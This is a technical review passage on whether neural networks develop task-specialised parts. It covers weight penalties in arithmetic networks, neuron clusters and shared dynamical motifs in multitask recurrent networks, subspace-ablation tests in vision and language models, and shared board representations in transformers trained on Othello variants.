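Shi and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of a training penalty. They trained networks to apply five rules to seven-digit binary numbers: a + b, a × b, a², b² and a(a + b). Each network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and gave all five answers at once. The researchers added to the loss an L1 penalty on the absolute size of the weights, and trained 30 networks at each penalty strength.

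To measure specialisation, they removed one weight at a time and recorded how much each rule's output changed. For each rule they kept the quarter of the weights in each layer with the largest effects. They then worked out how each weight's importance was divided among the rules. If p(r) is the share that belongs to rule r, the weight's score is

z = [p(1)² + … + p(5)² − 1/5] / (1 − 1/5)

A weight scores 1 if it matters for only one rule, 0 if it matters equally for all five, and (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 0.38, if it matters equally for just two. The layer's score, M, is the average of its weights' scores, with more important weights counting for more.

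| Strength of L1 penalty | Median M, second block of weights | Median M, deepest block of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.277 |
| 1 | 0.440 | 0.481 |
| 5 | Intermediate | 0.883 |

The researchers used a faster estimate of each weight's effect for this table. At strength 5, specialisation in the deepest block rose from 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the data to 0.883 after 5,000. Doubling the strength to 10 did not increase it further. The first block stayed comparatively unspecialised throughout.

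The form of the penalty mattered as much as its strength. An L2 penalty, which grows with the square of each weight, left many more weights in use than an L1 penalty and gave much lower scores in the deeper layers. An L1 penalty pulls each weight toward zero with the same force whatever its size, so it can bring a weight to zero unless the weight reduces the loss enough. The pull of an L2 penalty weakens as the weight shrinks, so small contributions to several rules survive.

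Shi and colleagues suggest that early layers stay shared because their features are common to many rules and strongly correlated, which makes it hard for the penalty to assign them to one rule. Their mathematical argument applies to a linear approximation of the network, and they present it as an interpretation.

The weights selected for one rule could largely perform that rule on their own. The researchers rebuilt a(a + b) by passing the output of the addition weights to the multiplication weights, with no further training. With strong penalties, this combination was at least as accurate as the full network. The extracted parts are reusable, but the researchers supplied the routing that the double-addition network had failed to learn.

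A score of 0.883 still doesn't mean that the network consists of five modules. The tests kept one rule's weights and removed the rest, so they show only whether those weights are enough for that rule. They didn't remove one rule's weights and check whether the network could still apply the other four rules. The sets of weights were also only modestly selective in a further experiment, in which one rule counted five times as much in training as each of the others. Even in the best of these conditions, each set did only 16 to 19 percentage points better on its own rule than on the others, relative to the full network. Scoring the answers digit by digit makes this gap smaller, since a guess at a binary digit is often right.

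In the same experiment, specialisation was higher in the conditions where every rule improved. Emphasising a × b or a(a + b) improved all five rules, while emphasising a² or b² improved the emphasised rule and harmed the others. This suggests that specialised parts don't have to come at the expense of other tasks.

### What could act in large-scale training

Large language models normally train without an L1 penalty or a wiring cost, the two interventions with the clearest effects. Many do use weight decay, which acts like the L2 penalty that had little effect in the five-rule networks. They also minimise cross-entropy, the loss under which Bullinaria's populations evolved no split, but his networks were too small for this to be strong evidence about models with billions of weights.

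Interference can occur in any network with shared weights. Large-scale training usually mixes many kinds of text in each step, so each update averages their gradients. This limits forgetting, but gradients that push a weight in opposite directions still partly cancel. Limited capacity is also a plausible cause, since even a very large model may have more to represent than it has neurons. In the experiments, the outcome depends on the load relative to capacity, not on the number of weights.

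The range of the data could also have an effect. Dorrell and colleagues suggest this by comparing their restrictions to weight decay and to activation functions that rule out negative values. The comparison is looser for current language models, because many use functions that allow small negative activations, and their training seldom penalises activations directly. Starting weights matter in every network, but the conserved imbalance in the two-neuron theory wouldn't last, because weight decay shrinks h² and |w|² at the same rate and their difference fades during training.

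A language model's layout mostly favours sharing, because all its tasks use the same input and output layers. By contrast, the five-rule networks had separate outputs, and Béna and Goodman's groups specialised most when their inputs were separate. The increase in specialisation towards the last layers may therefore not carry over to language models, whose last layers have to produce words for every task.

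## Do tasks get their own neurons, or their own directions in a shared population?

The recurrent networks that neuroscientists use as models of the brain also have the same inputs and outputs for every task. Some develop groups of neurons that only a few tasks depend on, but in others with the same layout and tasks, most neurons respond to everything. Networks of the second kind either lack specialised parts or have parts that are directions in the joint activity of many neurons. There is a similar dispute about the brain, with experiments and theories both for and against specialised single neurons, as Johnston and Fusi point out in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*.

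### Neurons for steps that tasks have in common

In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 256 neurons on 20 tasks, most of which neuroscientists commonly give to animals. The network receives stimuli that each have a direction on a circle, a signal that marks when to wait and when to respond, and a rule signal that identifies the task. It answers with a direction. In the task called Go, the correct answer is the direction of the stimulus, and in Anti it is the opposite direction. In DM1, a decision-making task, the network has to report which of two stimuli is stronger. Some other tasks add a delay, so the network has to remember a stimulus. Others add a second type of stimulus, which the network may have to ignore.

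For each neuron and task, the researchers calculated the task variance, which is how much the neuron's activation varies across the task's stimuli when there is no noise. Suppose a neuron has activations of 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 on four Anti stimuli, and 0.9 on every DM1 stimulus. Its task variance is about 0.12 for Anti and 0 for DM1. The neuron is more active on average in DM1, but it carries no information about the stimulus there. To compare two tasks, the researchers used the fractional task variance:

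FTV(A, B) = [V(A) − V(B)] / [V(A) + V(B)]

where V is the task variance. The result is 1 for a neuron that varies only in task A, −1 for one that varies only in task B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both.

This is a measure of selectivity, so it can't show which neurons the network needs. The researchers therefore sorted the neurons into about 15 clusters with similar task variances, silenced one cluster at a time, and tested all 20 tasks. One cluster was specialised for the Anti tasks. Two others were each specialised for decisions about one type of stimulus. Another was selective both in tasks that compare two stimuli immediately and in tasks that compare them across a delay. The clusters therefore correspond more to steps that several tasks share than to whole tasks.

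In two of the tasks, the network receives two types of stimulus, and the rule signal determines which type to judge and which to ignore. Silencing one group of neurons made the network fail when it had to judge the first type, but did not impair its performance on the other decision tasks. Silencing a different group did the same for the second type. Silencing a third group impaired all the decision tasks. The first two groups are modules in the sense used here, and both pass their signals to a shared part that makes the decision.

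*Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* (Pugavko, Maslennikov and Nekorkin, 2023) describes a similar mixture in networks whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, as biological neurons do. After training on 12 tasks, these networks had some specialised clusters and others with mixed responses.

### A vision network for faces and objects

Specialised neurons also appear in networks that recognise photographs. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained networks to recognise objects, faces, or both with the same weights. Networks trained on only one task did poorly on the other. If one set of general visual features had been enough for both tasks, a network trained on both would have had little need for separate parts.

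The network that learned both face and object recognition developed largely separate systems for them, although nothing in its design reserved any neurons for faces. When the researchers silenced the neurons that mattered most for one task, performance on that task fell much more than performance on the other. The separation was clearest in the later layers.

Dobs and colleagues also found separation for other visual categories, so faces are not unique, but the degree of separation varied. Part of the effect may arise because faces and objects have different output neurons. The five-rule arithmetic networks also had separate outputs, and their specialisation increased towards the end of the network.

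### The activation function makes a large difference

The clusters in the recurrent network depended on the activation function, which is the fixed nonlinear function that converts a neuron's total input into its activation. The 2019 study trained 256 networks, covering every combination of four activation functions, two layouts, two kinds of starting weights, and several strengths of penalty on weights and on activity.

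| Activation function | Range of activations | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero | 0 upwards, without limit | More than five clusters |
| Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU | Above 0, without limit | More than five clusters |
| Tanh, an S-shaped function | −1 to 1 | Two clusters |
| Rectified tanh, which replaces tanh's negative values with zero | 0 to 1 | Two clusters |

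More than 80% of the ReLU and softplus networks had over five clusters. About 80% of the networks with either form of tanh had two, the minimum the clustering method allowed. The activation function had a larger effect than any other choice, including the L1 penalty on weights that strongly increased specialisation in the five-rule networks. The two results may not conflict, because the five-rule study scored individual weights and this one scored neurons.

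Saha and colleagues repeated the comparison for Anti and DM1, which share no computational requirements. They counted a neuron as specialised if its FTV was above 0.5 or below −0.5. In softplus networks, 74% of neurons were specialised, compared with only 30% in tanh networks. Both kinds of network reached more than 95% accuracy on every task, so poor learning doesn't explain the difference.

The activation function also affects feedforward networks, not just recurrent ones. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024), networks with one hidden layer learned to sort four clusters of inputs into two classes. The hidden activity in tanh networks came to reflect the two classes, while in ReLU networks it preserved more of the arrangement of the original four clusters. During training, other groupings of the clusters became harder to read from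 the tanh networks and easier to read from the ReLU networks.

Even with the same activation function, neurons can become more or less specialised depending on how the network learns its tasks. The 2019 study also trained networks on one task after another, using a technique that protects the weights important for earlier tasks. In these networks, most neurons had mixed responses across the two tasks that require ignoring one type of stimulus, instead of falling into separate groups. By contrast, Wu, Deng and colleagues found the most modular wiring when they added tasks gradually. The studies used different training methods, and one measured responses while the other measured connections, so neither result refutes the other.

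### Patterns of activity that several tasks share

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied what the clusters compute. They trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks similar to those in the 2019 study and located the networks' fixed points. A recurrent network's state is the list of all its neurons' activations at one moment. With a constant input, the state often moves towards a fixed point, where it stops changing.

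In tasks that require remembering a direction, many of these fixed points form a ring. The stimulus moves the network's state to a particular place on the ring, and the state stays there after the stimulus ends, which stores the direction. During the delay, the ring lies along directions in state space that don't affect the output. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates into directions that do, and the network responds. Driscoll and colleagues call such a structure a dynamical motif.

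To test whether two tasks use the same motif, the researchers changed the network's input from one task's rule to the other's in steps of 5% and tracked the fixed points. They counted the motif as shared if the relevant fixed points moved smoothly all the way. Tasks that require remembering a direction shared a ring of fixed points. Two tasks that require remembering only which of two categories a stimulus belongs to shared a pair of fixed points, one for each category. But the relevant fixed point jumped when the input changed between the rule for responding immediately towards the stimulus and the rule for responding away from it after a delay. The test is better at detecting sharing than at ruling it out, because a different path between the two inputs might avoid the jump.

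Silencing the clusters had effects that fit the motifs. Silencing a cluster involved in delayed responses stopped the ring from turning properly at the moment of response. It reduced performance only on tasks with a delayed response, and it hardly changed the fixed points in those tasks during the stimulus period. But the match between clusters and motifs is only approximate. The boundary between clusters depends on an arbitrary threshold, and for two of the memory motifs the researchers silenced two neighbouring clusters together.

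The networks could also reuse existing motifs to learn a new task. The MemoryAnti task requires remembering a direction and then responding in the opposite one. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on two other tasks that together involve remembering and reversing a direction, then froze all the weights except those that carry the rule signal for the new task. These networks learned MemoryAnti about as fast and as well as networks that had first learned all 14 other tasks. Networks without a motif for the reversal learned much more slowly, and those with no earlier training learned slowly or not at all.

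This looks like the reuse that the double-addition network did not develop. The wiring might explain the difference, because Driscoll and colleagues' tasks receive stimuli through the same input neurons and respond through the same output neurons, whereas each of the two sums had its own input and output neurons. Spare capacity doesn't explain it, since Driscoll and colleagues also found shared motifs in networks nearly ten times as large and without noise. They suggest that the sharing reflects the way their tasks are built from common steps, perhaps with some contribution from gradient training.

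They found shared motifs in tanh networks as well. The similarities between tasks followed nearly the same pattern as in softplus networks, but the groups did not line up with single neurons. Their explanation is that motifs which could disturb one another need to occupy perpendicular directions. Two patterns of activity x and y are perpendicular if

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ = 0

Two activation patterns are perpendicular when the products of their activations, taken neuron by neuron, sum to zero. If activations can be negative, these products can cancel, so perpendicular patterns can share neurons, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. If activations cannot be negative, the sum is zero only when every product is zero, so no neuron can be active in both patterns.

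This can't be the whole explanation, because neurons with a rectified tanh can't be negative either, yet most networks that used them in the 2019 study had only two clusters. Driscoll and colleagues also assume a penalty on activity, but the 2019 study found that such a penalty mattered much less than the activation function. An upper limit on activations may also make a difference, though neither study explains why.

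### Three levels of separation

If a tanh network's parts don't line up with its neurons, silencing neurons is the wrong test. Saha and colleagues developed a method that finds directions for two tasks and then removes them. It takes the network's state h, a list of 256 activations, and converts it into a new list

z = Qh

where Q is a table of 256 × 256 numbers. The new list has three blocks: one for task A, one for task B, and a remainder for everything else. The method has a level for each of the three tests described earlier, and the levels differ in what Q may do.

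| Level | What Q may do | What separation would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Put the neurons in a new order | Each task has its own neurons |
| Rotation | Turn the whole space without changing lengths or angles | The tasks use perpendicular directions |
| General linear map | Also stretch and skew the space, within a limit | The tasks use different directions, at any angle |

A variant of the earlier two-neuron network shows why rotation can help. Suppose it performs one task at a time, and has to carry a signal a in task A and an equally variable signal b in task B. Its activations are

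task A: (a/√2, a/√2)

task B: (b/√2, −b/√2)

Each neuron varies equally in both tasks, so its FTV is 0. If we plot one neuron on each axis, activity in task A lies on a line rising at 45° and activity in task B on a line falling at 45°. The later weights read a along the rising line and b along the falling one. Silencing the first neuron changes the activity in task A to (0, a/√2), so the readout falls to a/2. It also halves the readout of b in task B. If we rotate the axes by 45°, one axis carries all of a and the other all of b.

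| Removed | Signal left in task A | Signal left in task B |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 50% | 50% |
| Second neuron | 50% | 50% |
| Rising direction | 0% | 100% |
| Falling direction | 100% | 0% |

Now suppose the activity is (a, 0) in task A and (0.8b, 0.6b) in task B. The activity in each task lies along a line, and the two lines are about 37° apart, so no rotation can put them on separate perpendicular axes. Removing the horizontal component erases the activity in task A, but also reduces the activity in task B to (0, 0.6b). A general linear map can use skewed axes, one along each line. Removing the component along task A's axis then leaves the activity in task B unchanged.

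Skewing the space is risky when the two lines are very close together, because tiny differences in activity then determine which task a signal belongs to. Saha and colleagues therefore limit the map's condition number, which is the most it stretches the space in any direction divided by the least. A rotation has a condition number of 1. The map that separates two equally long patterns at an angle θ has a condition number of 1 / tan(θ/2), which is 3 in this example.

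### How the method finds and tests the directions

Saha and colleagues train Q together with two simple linear readouts. One readout has to produce the correct answers to task A from A's block alone, and the other has to do the same for task B. The quantity they minimise is

loss = L(f_A(z_A), y_A) + L(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λR

Here f_A and f_B are the readouts, z_A and z_B are the two blocks, y_A and y_B are the correct answers, and L is the error. R keeps Q within its level, and λ sets the strength of R. This loss rewards blocks that contain enough information for their own task. It doesn't penalise a block that also contains information about the other task, and it doesn't require the network to depend on either block.

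Ablation then tests whether the network depends on them. At every time step, the researchers convert the state into z, set one block to zero, convert the result back with the inverse of Q, and let the network continue. They test each task on 500 new trials and summarise the damage in a double-dissociation index:

DDI = max(0, min(S_A, S_B) − max(C_A, C_B))

S_A is the drop in accuracy on task A after removing A's own block, and C_A is the drop on task A after removing B's block. S_B and C_B are the corresponding drops for task B. The index subtracts the larger side effect (C_A or C_B) from the smaller intended effect (S_A or S_B), so a large effect on one task can't make up for a small one on the other. The hypothetical damage matrix described earlier had raw drops of 40 and 35 points on the diagonal and 4 and 6 points off it, so its index is 0.35 − 0.06 = 0.29.

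For Anti and DM1, the results depend on both the activation function and the level.

| Level | DDI, softplus network | DDI, tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, chosen by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, removing the neurons with the most extreme FTV values did at least as much unintended damage as intended damage. A search for a better choice of neurons raised the score only to 0.08. Rotation gave a clear double dissociation, so the tanh network has separable parts for Anti and DM1 even though it has hardly any specialised neurons. These parts are still less separable than those in the softplus network.

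The exact scores could be too low or too high. Every rotation is also a general linear map, so the best general map can't be worse than the best rotation. Yet the softplus score fell from 0.73 for rotations to 0.70 for general maps, so the search doesn't always find the best map. The scores for general maps are also the highest across all the block sizes and condition number limits the researchers tried. During training, they saved several versions of each map and kept the one with the best estimated selective damage. The final test used new trials, but these choices could still make the scores somewhat higher than a single attempt would give.

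### A case in which rotation fails

Saha and colleagues also trained ten tanh networks on a task in which the input contains both motion and colour, and a context signal determines which one the network should report. Choosing neurons gave a score near zero, and so did rotation, with blocks of any size from 2 to 50 dimensions. General linear maps gave a score of about 0.28 with 15 dimensions per block, and larger blocks hardly improved it. The directions for motion and colour are therefore different, but not perpendicular.

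| Block removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Guessing between the two possible answers gives 50% accuracy, so the network can barely judge motion once the motion block is removed, while its accuracy on colour falls by less than 4 points. The highest possible index here is about 0.37, because accuracy can fall by only about 37 points before it reaches chance, so an index of 0.28 is about three quarters of the maximum.

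In the last row, removing the activity outside the two blocks lowers accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so the network also depends on that activity. Motion and colour are separable, but both also rely on activity that they share or that exists in several copies.

These networks also carry information in directions that they hardly use. The single direction that best predicted the motion signal accounted for 77% of its variation, and the one that best predicted the colour signal accounted for 76%. The two directions were almost perpendicular. However, removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

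### Could a flexible map separate anything?

A general map on 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so it might find a separation in almost any network. This worry is justified for information, because a general map can separate any two patterns that don't lie on the same line, as in the two-neuron example, and 256 dimensions leave plenty of room for different lines. Successful readouts are therefore weak evidence of separate parts. The ablation test is harder to pass because the network's own weights must still perform one task after the other task's block is removed.

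The most convincing control applies the same method to tasks that should not separate. In DM1, the network reports which of two stimuli is stronger, and DlyDM1 adds a delay between them. DlyDM1 should need everything that DM1 needs, so a double dissociation between them would suggest that the method creates separations. The best score for any general map was 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.000 in tanh networks. For DM1 and a version in which the network has to ignore a second type of stimulus, the best scores were 0.048 and 0.002, respectively. The maps failed to separate either pair, even though they had the same flexibility and the correct answers to learn from.

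Two further controls used the motion and colour networks. For each learned map, the researchers generated 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts but in random directions. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps. This shows that flexibility alone doesn't produce the separation, but it is a weak test because the random maps weren't trained to separate anything. The researchers therefore also trained maps on shuffled answers, and these had an average index of 0.010. This rules out the possibility that training would produce the same separation with any set of answers. Training on the correct answers could still exaggerate a weak separation, so the pairs of related tasks matter more.

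Together, these controls make it unlikely that the method produces a double dissociation in every network. Another useful check would be to apply it to networks with random weights but newly trained outputs, because learning a weight mask can produce a working subnetwork even from untrained weights. It would also help to test many more task pairs and compare their scores with how much computation each pair shares.

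### Content and style, grammar and meaning

Saha and colleagues also applied their method to existing vision and language models. They rendered each of 800 photographs in the styles of 800 pictures, which gave 640,000 training images. They then trained Q to place images of the same scene close together in one block, regardless of style, and images in the same style close together in another block, regardless of scene.

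To test the blocks, the researchers took 10,000 new images, made from 100 scenes and 100 styles, and found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each block. The style score compares how many neighbours share the image's style in the style block with how many do in the content block. The content score compares how many share its content in the content block with how many do in the style block. A score of 1 means that neighbours share the property equally often in both blocks. The results below are for Swin Base, a transformer for images.

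| Level | Style score | Content score |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| General linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most other models showed the same pattern. The main exceptions were the ResNets, an older family of image classifiers, for which even general maps gave scores below 1.3. The scores for Swin Base stayed close to 1 when the researchers trained the maps on shuffled labels. In a test with pictures of digits, the method did not separate an image's content from the digit it showed. No method should, because the content determines the digit.

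Some of the vision maps distorted the space a great deal, with condition numbers around 10,000. By the formula for two equally long patterns, such a map could separate even lines about a hundredth of a degree apart. Slight noise would hide a difference that small. But Saha and colleagues found good separation across a wide range of condition numbers, so the result doesn't depend on these extreme cases.

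The language experiments used three models with between 160 million and 1.5 billion weights. One block had to group sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words, and the other had to group paraphrases. The score is the fraction of a block's retrieval accuracy that the other block fails to match, so 0 means no advantage and 1 means the other block finds nothing. In the largest model, GPT-2 XL, choosing neurons gave 0 for both grammar and meaning. Rotation gave 0.85 for grammar and 0.48 for meaning, and a general linear map gave 0.95 and 0.79. The grammar result is more striking because the sentences in each set had very few words in common. Paraphrases often repeat words, so part of the score for meaning could come from vocabulary.

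In the abstract, the researchers describe content and style, and grammar and meaning, as dissociating when they ablate a subspace, but their experiments test retrieval by comparing which images or sentences lie close together in each block. They did not remove a block from a running model and measure what it could no longer do. The results therefore show that the models represent these properties in different directions, but not that they use those directions separately. The single directions for motion and colour, for example, carried plenty of information even though the network barely depended on them.

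The language results have a further limitation, because the researchers averaged each sentence's activity over all its words. A language model doesn't use that average to predict the next word, so a separation found in the average may not exist in the activity the model uses.

Saha and colleagues also compared the blocks with brain scans. The style block better predicted activity in early visual areas, while the content block better predicted activity in areas that help to recognise objects. In the brain's language areas, the meaning block predicted activity better than the grammar block, but the model's full activity predicted it better than either. These results suggest that the blocks capture distinctions that also matter outside the models, but the evidence is correlational. The researchers propose a causal test: removing the content block from a vision model and checking whether the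 model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures.

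## What happens when one network learns games with conflicting rules?

Saha and colleagues had to search for the directions that separate content from style, because nobody knows in advance how a vision model should represent a photograph. Board games are easier to study because the moves played so far determine exactly what is on the board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on pairs of games in which the same moves can produce different boards, so they could compare a network's activations with the correct board under each set of rules.

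### Othello and the internal board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who has no such move misses a turn. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and black moves first.

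In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the list of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or the board. The training games consisted of random legal moves, so the best prediction is an equal probability for every legal move. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT assigns to illegal moves stays low, reaching about 7% near the end of the game.

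Li and colleagues used probes to recover the board from the network's activations. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match it. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that linear probes are enough, provided they label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player whose turn it is. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with other language models.

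Researchers often call this internal board a world model. Chawla and colleagues use the term for a representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state behind the data, and add that having one doesn't imply understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts this sense of the term but objects to drawing wider conclusions from it, because a system can reason well with a model it has acquired and still be unable to acquire another.

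Even the narrower claim needs more evidence than an accurate probe. Cao and colleagues cite a version of Othello-GPT, trained on championship games, that sometimes predicts a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. The version trained on random games does not have this problem, and *MetaOthello* also uses random games.

### Four games and one set of weights

The study uses ordinary Othello, called Classic, and three variants. The exact rule for NoMidFlip comes from the description of the training data, *MetaOthello*, on Hugging Face.

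| Game | Which moves are legal | What happens to trapped discs | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Those that trap a disc | All change colour | None |
| NoMidFlip | Those that trap a disc | Only the two at the ends of each trapped line change colour | None |
| DelFlank | Those next to one of the player's own discs | All leave the board | The starting discs are spread out |
| Iago | As in Classic | As in Classic | Each square has a different token |

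Iago is Classic with the square names scrambled. It tests whether a network represents a game the same way when its input looks different. NoMidFlip and DelFlank keep Classic's square names but change its rules.

Chawla and colleagues trained one network on each game alone, then others on equal mixtures of two games, with 20 million sequences from each game. Every network has eight layers, each with eight attention heads, and represents each move by 512 activations per layer. Nothing in the input identifies the game, so a network trained on a mixture has to infer it from the moves. According to *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), transformers generalise more easily over several rules when the input specifies the active rule than when they have to infer it.

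The researchers scored the predictions with

α = 1 − D(P, Q) / D(P, U)

where P is the correct set of probabilities for the next move, Q is the network's prediction, and U gives every move on the board the same probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a prediction is from the correct probabilities. A perfect network scores 1, and one that guesses evenly scores 0. Every network scored above 0.98 on the games it had learned, and mixed training cost only about half a percentage point.

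### An opening that leads to two boards

In the opening c4, c3, c2, f4, g4 (letters are columns, numbers are rows), each of the first four moves traps a single disc, so Classic and NoMidFlip produce the same board. Row 4 then has a black disc on c4 and white discs on d4, e4 and f4. Black's move to g4 traps all three white discs. All three turn black in Classic, but only d4 and f4 do in NoMidFlip.

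This one disc changes what white can do next.

| White's next move | Legal in Classic | Legal in NoMidFlip | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| b2, c5 or g3 | Yes | Yes | 20.8% each |
| e3 | Yes | No | 12.5% |
| b4, c6 or h4 | No | Yes | 8.3% each |

The probabilities in the last column depend on how likely each game is. With random play, the probability of an opening is 1 divided by the product of the numbers of legal moves at each turn. Those numbers are 4, 3, 4, 6 and 5 in both games, so the opening has a probability of 1 in 1,440 in each, and the two games are equally likely. White then has four legal moves in Classic and six in NoMidFlip. The correct probability of c5 is therefore 0.5/4 + 0.5/6, or 20.8%, and that of e3 is 0.5/4, or 12.5%.

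The next move may show which game is being played. If white plays e3, the game must be Classic, and if white plays h4, it must be NoMidFlip. If white plays c5, both games are still possible, but Classic becomes more likely, at 60% to 40%, because c5 was one of four options in Classic and one of six in NoMidFlip.

A network that gave all seven moves the same probability would still have an α of about 0.96 at this point. To score above 0.98, the network therefore needs information about both versions of e4 and about how likely each game is, not just a list of moves that are legal in either game.

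### How the two games share a board

The network could meet these demands with two separate sub-networks, each with its own representation of the board. Chawla and colleagues tested this by training a separate linear probe for each game on activations from the same mixed network. Each probe has 192 directions per layer, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. For Classic and NoMidFlip, the matching directions had a similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

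They then tested whether the network uses these directions. While the network processed a game, they added a direction such as "this square is mine" to the activations in all eight layers. They compared the moves the network ranked highest with the legal moves on the altered board and counted the errors. Directions found with Classic games changed NoMidFlip predictions nearly as accurately as NoMidFlip's own directions did. This also worked between Classic and DelFlank, although their directions had a similarity of only about 0.67.

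If each game had its own board in its own part of the network, editing Classic's board should not affect moves in NoMidFlip. The result is therefore good evidence against a full partition. It is less precise evidence about individual layers, because the researchers edited all of them at once and may have used a stronger edit than necessary, having not fully optimised its strength.

The directions for Classic and Iago looked unrelated at first, with a similarity of 0.03, which is what random directions would give. Rotating the whole space to best line up one game's directions with the other's raised the similarity to 0.98. A rotation in 512 dimensions can partly line up even 192 unrelated directions, and random sets reached 0.68 after the same procedure. The gap between 0.68 and 0.98 is large enough to show that the two boards have nearly the same geometry.

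A second test used one rotation for all layers, estimated from activations, and applied it to new games. The researchers gave the network a Classic game, rotated its activations at one layer, and compared its output with the correct moves in Iago's scrambled notation. Without the rotation, α was about −2.9, far worse than guessing evenly. Rotating the activations let the network predict Iago moves almost as well as it normally does. This worked at every layer except the last, which has no later layers to process the rotated activations.

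The Iago result is also compatible with two separate boards of the same shape. Two sets of 192 directions would fit side by side in 512 dimensions, which would explain the similarity of 0.03 before rotation. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a single shared board from two similar copies. Erasing Classic's board directions and checking whether the network can still play Iago would help distinguish them. Classic and NoMidFlip provide better evidence of sharing because their directions match without rotation.

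### A middle layer that identifies the game

In the example opening, the two games produce the same board except at e4. Chawla and colleagues calculated how often each square's state differs between Classic and NoMidFlip after sequences that are legal in both. The more often it differs, the less similar the mixed network's directions for that square are between the two games. By the last layer, this frequency accounted for 95% of the variation in similarity. The directions for "empty" stayed nearly identical, because in both games a square never becomes empty again once it is occupied.

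The network also represents which game is more likely. The researchers trained linear probes to estimate the probability of Classic, and compared them with a probe that received only the list of moves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls such a baseline a floor, the score that simple inputs already make possible. The probes did no better than the floor in layers 1 to 4, but were about 90% accurate from layer 5 onwards. When a sequence ended with a move that only Classic allows, such as e3 in the example, the estimated probability of NoMidFlip fell towards zero most reliably in layers 5 and 6.

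To test whether this estimate affects the network's moves, Chawla and colleagues subtracted the probe's direction for Classic from its direction for NoMidFlip. They added the difference to the activations at one layer at a time, on sequences legal in both games. This made moves that fit NoMidFlip significantly more likely when done at layer 5, but had little or no effect at any other layer.

The probing and steering results both suggest that the network begins to process the two games differently at layer 5. But steering adds a signal instead of removing one, so it doesn't show that the network depends on a particular part of that layer. The paper doesn't identify which neurons and attention heads are involved.

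Together with the shared board directions, these results are evidence against the network having separate sub-networks for Classic and NoMidFlip. The two games largely share a representation of the board, and a signal in a middle layer affects which rules determine the output. This leaves open whether to call the network one agent or several. The arrangement resembles the recurrent networks of Driscoll and colleagues, in which tasks share patterns of activity and a rule signal selects among them, except that this network has to produce the signal itself.

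It is unclear how Classic's directions can edit a NoMidFlip board almost perfectly when the network carries different information about the two boards in ambiguous positions. Steering at layer 5 also changed the network's moves without much effect on what the later board probes could read. Chawla and colleagues suggest that nonlinear mechanisms, which linear probes can't detect, may be involved. Averaging could also explain part of the discrepancy, because the two games agree about most squares, so a shared direction can do well overall even if it fails on the few where they conflict.

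### Why DelFlank leads to an earlier choice

An opening seldom stays ambiguous between Classic and DelFlank for long, because DelFlank usually allows many more moves. Suppose an opening is legal in both games and has the same probability in Classic as the earlier example, 1 in 1,440. If DelFlank offers 15 legal moves on each turn, the opening's probability there is 1 in 15⁵, or about 1 in 759,000, so Classic is about 527 times as likely. If white has four legal moves in Classic, the network should give each nearly 25%, and almost nothing to moves that only DelFlank allows.

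In training, a network loses almost nothing by treating every ambiguous sequence as Classic, because few DelFlank games stay legal in Classic for long. Chawla and colleagues estimate that of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19,500 are still legal in Classic after five moves, about 19 after ten, and fewer than one beyond the twelfth.

On ambiguous sequences, a probe at layer 5 of the mixed Classic–DelFlank network recovered the Classic board with about 99% accuracy, but the DelFlank board with only 67%. The DelFlank board is nearly always irrelevant on these sequences, and the network represents it poorly. In the Classic–NoMidFlip network, by contrast, both boards remain useful until a move settles which game it is.

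Steering towards DelFlank also has to happen earlier. Adding the DelFlank direction in the first few layers produced about 75% of the maximum possible shift towards DelFlank moves early in the game, and about 30% by move 30. It had almost no effect at layer 5, where steering towards NoMidFlip had worked best. Steering at layer 1 also raised the accuracy of the DelFlank board probe from 67.1% to 77.4%, so it changed which board the network computed, whereas steering towards NoMidFlip changed the moves but barely changed the board.

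Where the network chooses between the games thus seems to depend on how long both remain plausible. If so, the share of each game in training should matter too. If 99% of the training games were Classic, the opening that ended in g4 would be 99% likely to come from Classic, and the network might commit early there as well. Chawla and colleagues did not test this prediction, since they used only equal mixtures of two games.

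### One game in several languages

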